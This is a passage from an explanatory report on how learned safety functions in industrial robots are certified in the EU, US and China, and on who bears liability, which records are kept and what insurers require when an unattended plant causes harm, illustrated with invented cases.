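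Private certifiers, such as UL Solutions and the German TÜV companies, offer to assess this evidence. A maker usually pays for a certificate because its customers want one. Those customers have to check whether the certificate covers the neural network or only the camera's computer.

In 1988 OSHA allowed mechanical presses to start automatically when a light curtain sensed that the operator's hands had left the danger zone, but it required an independent organisation approved by OSHA to validate each installation. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had taken on the job, and manufacturers were therefore not using the technology. If few notified bodies in the EU are willing to assess learned safety functions, compulsory assessment could in effect ban them too.

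### China

Chinese policy has concentrated on getting factories to adopt AI. In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and seven other agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing. The plan's targets for 2027 are three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing, 1,000 advanced industrial AI agents and 500 typical applications to copy. The plan includes security work, such as protecting industrial models and training data, but does not appear to create an approval procedure for learned safety functions.

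The main legal duties come from the Work Safety Law, which applies to AI as it does to other technology. A company that introduces new equipment must understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and train its workers. Safety equipment must meet national or industry standards.

China bases many of these standards on international ones. GB/T 20438 corresponds to IEC 61508, GB/T 16855.1 to ISO 13849-1, and GB/T 19436 to the international standard for light curtains and similar devices. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, and "GB" a mandatory one. The Chinese versions often follow older editions. For example, GB 11291.1 (2011) and GB 11291.2 (2013) are based on earlier versions of ISO 10218, so a seller can't assume that a product designed to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 meets the Chinese standards.

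China's compulsory product certification covers a catalogue of goods that apparently does not include industrial robots themselves. Robots can get a voluntary certificate, the CR mark, which a customer or a local subsidy programme can require. In this respect, the Chinese system is closer to the American one than to the European one, although the state has a larger role in writing the standards.

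### One person detector in three markets

Suppose a company makes a camera with a trained network that stops a robot when it recognises a person in the cell. The network's weights are frozen, and the company sells the detector as a separate product from February 2027. Its test team has staged 3,000 entries into the cell, and the detector caught every one.

| Question | European Union | United States | China |
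|---|---|---|---|
| Does the safety function need outside approval before sale? | Yes on the broad reading, and at present probably on the narrow one too | No | Apparently not |
| Who judges the evidence? | Notified body and maker | Maker, integrator and employer, with a private certifier if someone hires one | Maker, integrator and employer, with a voluntary certifier if someone hires one |
| What can they measure it against? | The regulation's safety requirements and partly suitable standards | R15.06 and ISO 13849-1 | GB and GB/T standards |
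| What happens after retraining? | The maker needs additional approval if the change may affect safety | The certificate's terms decide, and the employer should reassess | The certificate's terms decide, and the employer should reassess |

In every jurisdiction, the tests show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one entry in 1,000, provided that the staged entries resemble real ones. A fleet like the earlier one, with 1,000 cells and four entries a month in each, has 48,000 entries a year, so the test results are compatible with up to about 48 missed people a year. This is far too many unless a certified light curtain backs up the detector.

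In Europe, a notified body has to certify a learned safety function before the first sale. It can refuse the certificate, ask for more tests or limit the intended use to cells that also have a light curtain. But it has no complete standard to apply, because TS 22440 is unfinished. Two notified bodies could therefore reach different decisions, and the maker can choose which one to approach. A certificate already issued under the 2006 directive stays valid until it expires, but the European Commission's expert group noted that the product may still need a supplementary certificate for the new AI requirements.

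In the United States, the company can start selling without that review. An integrator's safety engineer may be the first to question the figure of 3,000 entries, or nobody may question it. A large car maker will probably demand a private certificate and run its own trials. A small metal shop that wants to run one cell at night may rely on the brochure, although OSHA holds it responsible for its technicians' safety. The lockout rule gives those technicians some protection, since it applies to repairs whether or not the detector works.

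A Chinese buyer may face a similar problem. If the company filmed its staged entries in European plants, the network may also never have been exposed to the helmets, overalls and lighting in the Chinese factory. This distribution shift could raise the miss rate even if the product is unchanged. The factory's duty to understand new equipment is a good legal reason to repeat the test on site. At one staged entry a minute, 3,000 entries would take 50 hours.

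## Who is accountable when an unattended plant causes harm

The decisions that lead to an accident in an unattended plant are usually spread across several companies. One company builds the machines, another supplies the model, and a third connects them. The person who approves a restart may be in another town.

### The parties and their duties

| Party | Main duty before an accident | Main risk after one |
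|---|---|---|
| Machine maker | Design a safe machine and correct or recall unsafe ones | Liability for defects, even without carelessness |
| Model supplier | Supply software that is safe for its stated use | Liability as a software manufacturer |
| Integrator | Assess how the machines and software affect each other | Liability as the maker of the whole line |
| Plant owner and employer | Follow the instructions, maintain the line, train and protect workers | Fines, prosecution and claims from neighbours |
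| Remote operator | Follow procedures and respond to alarms | Dismissal or, in serious cases, prosecution |
| Certifier | Examine the evidence competently and independently | Negligence claims under national law |
| Insurer | Pay for covered losses | Disputes over the policy's conditions |

EU machinery law puts most of the duties on the manufacturer. An integrator counts as a manufacturer because the law treats machines that work together as one machine, and the EU expects the risk assessment to cover how they interact. A company that builds a line for its own use is also a manufacturer. A supplier of planning software has few duties under machinery law unless its software performs a safety function.

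A certifier's liability is less certain. In a 2017 case about breast implants, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national law determines when a notified body that failed in its duties must compensate people.

### When the owner becomes the manufacturer

An owner who changes a line can take over the manufacturer's legal duties. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the old machinery directive gave little guidance on which changes had this effect, so makers, integrators and outside experts had to judge for themselves. The new regulation defines a "substantial modification", which the European Union limits to changes that meet all of these conditions:

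1. Someone makes the change, physically or through software, after the machine first goes on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change has to repeat the conformity assessment for the affected machine. The table applies the definition to some invented examples.

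| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The supplier sends an update that the original risk assessment covered | No, because the manufacturer foresaw it |
| The owner retrains a valve controller, and the existing protection is still sufficient | No, because no new protection is needed |
| The owner retrains a robot to move faster, and the light curtain has to stand 160 mm further away | Unclear, because the owner moves a device but does not add one |
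| The owner lets transport vehicles into a robot cell, which then needs new scanners wired to the safety controller | Yes |

The fourth condition depends on what the change requires, so an owner cannot avoid the manufacturer's duties by leaving out a necessary scanner. But retraining can raise the risk without requiring any new device, and the owner then does not take on those duties. Importers and distributors face a stricter test, since they take on a manufacturer's duties if a change might affect compliance.

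If a maker's risk assessment covers future retraining by the owner within set limits, the maker remains the manufacturer. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a Dutch industry brochure, stresses thorough documentation. For a learned model, that would include the owner's reasons for treating each retraining as minor.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that go on sale or into use after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on 9 December covered by neither directive. Machines on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the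 old rules, so those rules will govern many factory accidents for years.

Software is now expressly a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), whether it runs in the plant or on a supplier's servers. The directive's introduction treats AI developers as manufacturers and explains that a court can find a product defective if it relies on an internet connection and becomes unsafe when the connection fails. This matters for any machine that depends on a remote control room.

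A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence does not cover defects due to software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control, and being able to send updates counts as control. A detector made worse by an update is therefore treated much like one that was defective when sold. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. However, it is not liable for the lack of an update that it supplied but the owner failed to install.

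If continued learning changes a product enough to count as a substantial modification, the law treats the result as a new product from that moment, and the ten-year period for bringing claims restarts. The directive uses the machinery regulation's definition of substantial modification, so the gap described above exists here too.

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court presumes some of this in certain situations.

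| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company does not disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
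| Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The European Union lists machine learning as an example of technology that can make proof excessively difficult, and the claimant does not have to explain how the model works. To obtain documents, the claimant must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to present its evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. For a learned controller, a readable timeline would be far more useful than a file of weights.

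Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control. This defence seems well suited to learned models. A supplier might use it for a rare model error, but it would probably fail if researchers had already published tests that expose the same type of error.

The directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for work, so it would not have helped a company in Ocado's position recover the cost of the Andover fire. A resident could claim for a private car damaged by smoke.

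### Which countries have adopted it

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and some will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

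In Germany, the Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The new German rules cover software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament five days before the deadline (*Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

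In a country that misses the deadline, an injured technician generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. The courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the technician may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

National laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland excludes the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the last presumption in the table easier to obtain. Courts may have to decide whether the directive permits the less demanding wording.

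### Fault-based claims and US law

Compensation for losses outside the directive, such as damage to a factory's own machines, usually depends on the contract or on proof that someone was careless. Carelessness is hard to prove when a model's behaviour comes from data the claimant has never seen. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier but later withdrew it.

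*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview that includes European Parliament member Brando Benifei, covers the gaps left by the withdrawal and how to assign responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing back AI liability rules. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

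In the United States, state law governs product liability. Claimants usually do not have to prove carelessness when a product differs from its intended design. If the design itself is at fault, many states require them to show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed. In a case about a robot cell, a claimant could more easily point to a missing presence sensor than explain how the supplier should have trained the network. Courts have not settled whether software sold by itself is a product. Broad pre-trial disclosure gives claimants good access to evidence.

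American workers' compensation pays injured employees without proof of fault but usually prevents them from suing their employer. Injured technicians and their families therefore often sue the equipment companies. After a robot killed the maintenance technician Wanda Holbrook at a Michigan car-parts factory in 2015, her husband sued five companies connected with the robots and the production line.

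### Criminal liability of employers

Managers who would not be liable in a civil claim can still face criminal penalties. South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, requires the people who run a company to set up and maintain a working safety management system. If they fail and a worker dies as a result, they face at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won. The law also protects contractors' workers at sites the company effectively controls, which is important for plants where most people who enter are outside technicians.

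A workplace accident meets the law's threshold if it kills at least one person, leaves at least two people needing six months or more of treatment, or involves at least three cases of the same occupational disease within a year. A fire that destroys an empty hall without seriously injuring anyone does not meet it. The law therefore gives managers a strong reason to protect visiting technicians, but little reason to investigate near misses on an empty floor.

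### An update, a jam and a restart

In this invented case, a line in Germany enters service in March 2027. When its conveyor jams, a technician opens the gate and the safety controller cuts the power. The planner waits until the technician reports by tablet that the cell is clear, then requests a remote operator's approval to restart. In November the supplier installs an update it describes as "faster recovery from jams". The new version requests approval as soon as the gate closes.

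A technician goes through the gate at 02:40 without locking out the conveyor. The gate swings shut behind her at 02:44, and the planner sends the operator a restart request. The operator checks a camera image that doesn't show the space behind the conveyor, and approves the request. The conveyor starts and crushes the technician's hand.

| Party | What its accuser would have to show | What it would have to show in reply |
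|---|---|---|
| Integrator | The operator could not see the whole danger zone, and nothing prevented a start with someone inside | Another safeguard covered the blind spot |
| Model supplier | The update made the planner unsafe and contributed to the accident | The fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions |
| Conveyor maker | The conveyor itself was defective | It stopped and started as designed |
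| Owner and employer | The company did not enforce lockout or review the update | Training records, lockout checks and a documented review |
| Remote operator | Approving the restart was careless | The image showed an empty cell, and the procedure allowed approval |
| Certifier, if there was one | It overlooked a flaw that it had a duty to examine | The restart system was outside its assignment |
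| Liability insurer | The loss falls within the policy | An exclusion applies, or the owner broke a relevant condition |

The integrator is in the weakest position because the line breaks the European Union's rule against restarting a machine while someone is in the danger zone, and a sensor behind the conveyor would have met that rule. A court would therefore probably presume that the line was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

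If the integrator agreed to the supplier's updates, they remain within its control, which weakens its case for blaming the update. The original design also relied on an uncertified planner to wait for the technician's report.

Under the directive, the operator's mistake does not reduce the integrator's liability to the technician, because the operator is a third party. Her own failure to lock out the conveyor might reduce it. Suppose her loss is €200,000 and the court considers her 20% at fault. If the integrator and the supplier are both liable, she can claim all of the remaining €160,000 from either one. If the integrator pays and the supplier's share is 30%, the integrator can recover €48,000 from the supplier. It recovers nothing if the supplier was a small company when it placed the software on the market and the integrator waived its right to recover in their contract.

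In Germany, statutory accident insurance would pay for the injured worker's treatment, and she generally could not sue her employer or colleagues unless they had acted intentionally. The insurer could then claim its costs from the integrator or supplier. The employer's main risks would be a penalty, the prosecution of individual managers and, if it had been grossly negligent, a claim from the insurer.

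Much of the responsibility could have shifted to the owner if it had retrained the planner without the integrator's agreement and the line had then needed a new presence sensor wired to the safety controller. In that case, the owner might have become the manufacturer. It would argue that the blind spot had existed from the start, in a part of the line it never changed, which is a defence under the directive if the owner can prove it.

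### Records needed to reconstruct the accident

| Record | What it would settle in this case |
|---|---|
| Gate, safety controller and motor signals | When the gate closed and the conveyor started |
| Model version and settings | Whether the November update was running |
| The planner's inputs and proposed action | Whether it received a report from the tablet, and what it requested |
| Results of software checks and the executed command | Whether a check failed, and whether the machine did what the planner proposed |
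| The operator's screen, response and any overrides | What the operator could see and how long the decision took |
| Entry and lockout records | Whether the technician was inside and had locked out the conveyor |

All the devices need synchronised clocks. If the gate's clock differs from the planner's by three seconds, investigators can't tell whether a request logged two seconds after the gate closed was made before or after it closed. The plant should also store copies of its records elsewhere, since a fire can destroy both the machine and its records.

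The amount of data is manageable. Two thousand signals recorded once a second at eight bytes each produce about 1.4 GB a day, or 500 GB a year. Twenty cameras at 4 megabits a second produce 864 GB a day. A plant could keep the signals for years but overwrite the video after a few weeks, unless a stop or an injury causes it to be saved automatically.

EU machinery law requires only some of these records. A machine must log interventions and new versions of its safety software, and keep this log for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machinery with software-based safety systems must also record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. A machine must collect evidence of changes to its installed software, but the law sets no retention period for that evidence.

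The planner in the invented case is not a safety system, so neither retention period covers its request to restart the conveyor, even though that request may be the most important record. One year is also too short for civil claims, because an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The plant could lawfully delete the decision data before that person sues.

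The regulation requires both logs "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so a company might refuse to give them to an injured technician. The technician has a good counterargument, because the liability directive requires disclosure of relevant evidence and makes no exception for these logs. No court appears to have decided the question. A machine without legally required logging is presumed defective, so a maker gains nothing by leaving it out.

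### The operator as moral crumple zone

The remote operator approved the restart, so the first internal report might blame "operator error". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, protecting the technology's reputation, even if they had little control over the system. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

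A later case fits her argument well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. American accident investigators criticised both the driver's inattention and Uber's weak safety management.

The driver in the Uber case had been streaming a television programme on a phone, which also supports an objection to Elish. Some operators are careless, and a rule that never blamed them could weaken their motivation to pay attention. The objection is less convincing for an operator who watches several plants all night, because people are poor at monitoring for rare events however motivated they are.

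The operator seldom pays the compensation. In 2009 the High Court in London held the oil company Total liable for the negligence of the supervisor on duty at Buncefield. The new EU directive goes further, since an operator's error doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. These rules protect the operator's savings, but the operator can still be fired or convicted, and the company can still close its investigation once it has found someone to blame.

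A fair standard would hold operators responsible only for decisions they had the information, time and authority to make well. In the invented case, the operator had the authority to refuse, but the camera image was misleading. Blame would be more reasonable if the screen had displayed "technician inside" and the operator had dismissed it. Investigators can tell these situations apart only if the plant records what the screen displayed, so good records protect careful operators as well as the company.

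### What insurers require

There seems to be no standard public insurance policy for lights-out factories. Requirements differ between insurers, but industrial property policies commonly cover fire protection, maintenance and changes in how a building is used. For unattended operation, an insurer might reasonably require:

- automatic fire extinguishing inside machines that use flammable cutting fluid, with a shut-off for the fluid pump;
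- alarms that reach a staffed control room by two independent routes;
- a trained person who can arrive within a set time;
- advance notice before anyone turns off sprinklers or detectors;
- regular tests of the remote stops, and notice of major changes to the control software.

The fourth condition addresses what happened at Andover, where staff turned off the sprinklers during the fire. The last condition is difficult to apply to learned models. An insurer that asked for notice of every update might receive dozens a year and have no way to judge them. It could instead ask for notice only of updates that change what the model may control or how often the safety system acts.

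An owner who breaches a policy condition does not always lose the whole claim. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer generally can't rely on a breach of such a condition if the owner shows that it could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. Suppose a policy requires someone to arrive within 30 minutes, but the nearest technician is an hour away. If an explosion destroys the hall in the first minute, the breach made no difference and the insurer probably has to pay. If a small fire grows for 50 minutes, the insurer has a strong defence.

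The owner's liability insurance may also exclude harm caused by the software. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Such an exclusion could apply to a language-model planner but probably not to a small network that sets a valve. The owner and the insurer might then argue over whether the planner or a missing sensor caused an injury.

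Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and technology insurance policies against the new directive, and to state clearly in contracts who is responsible for safety updates. An owner can also ask the integrator and the model supplier for proof of insurance, because a right to recover money from a supplier is worth little if the supplier has neither insurance nor assets.
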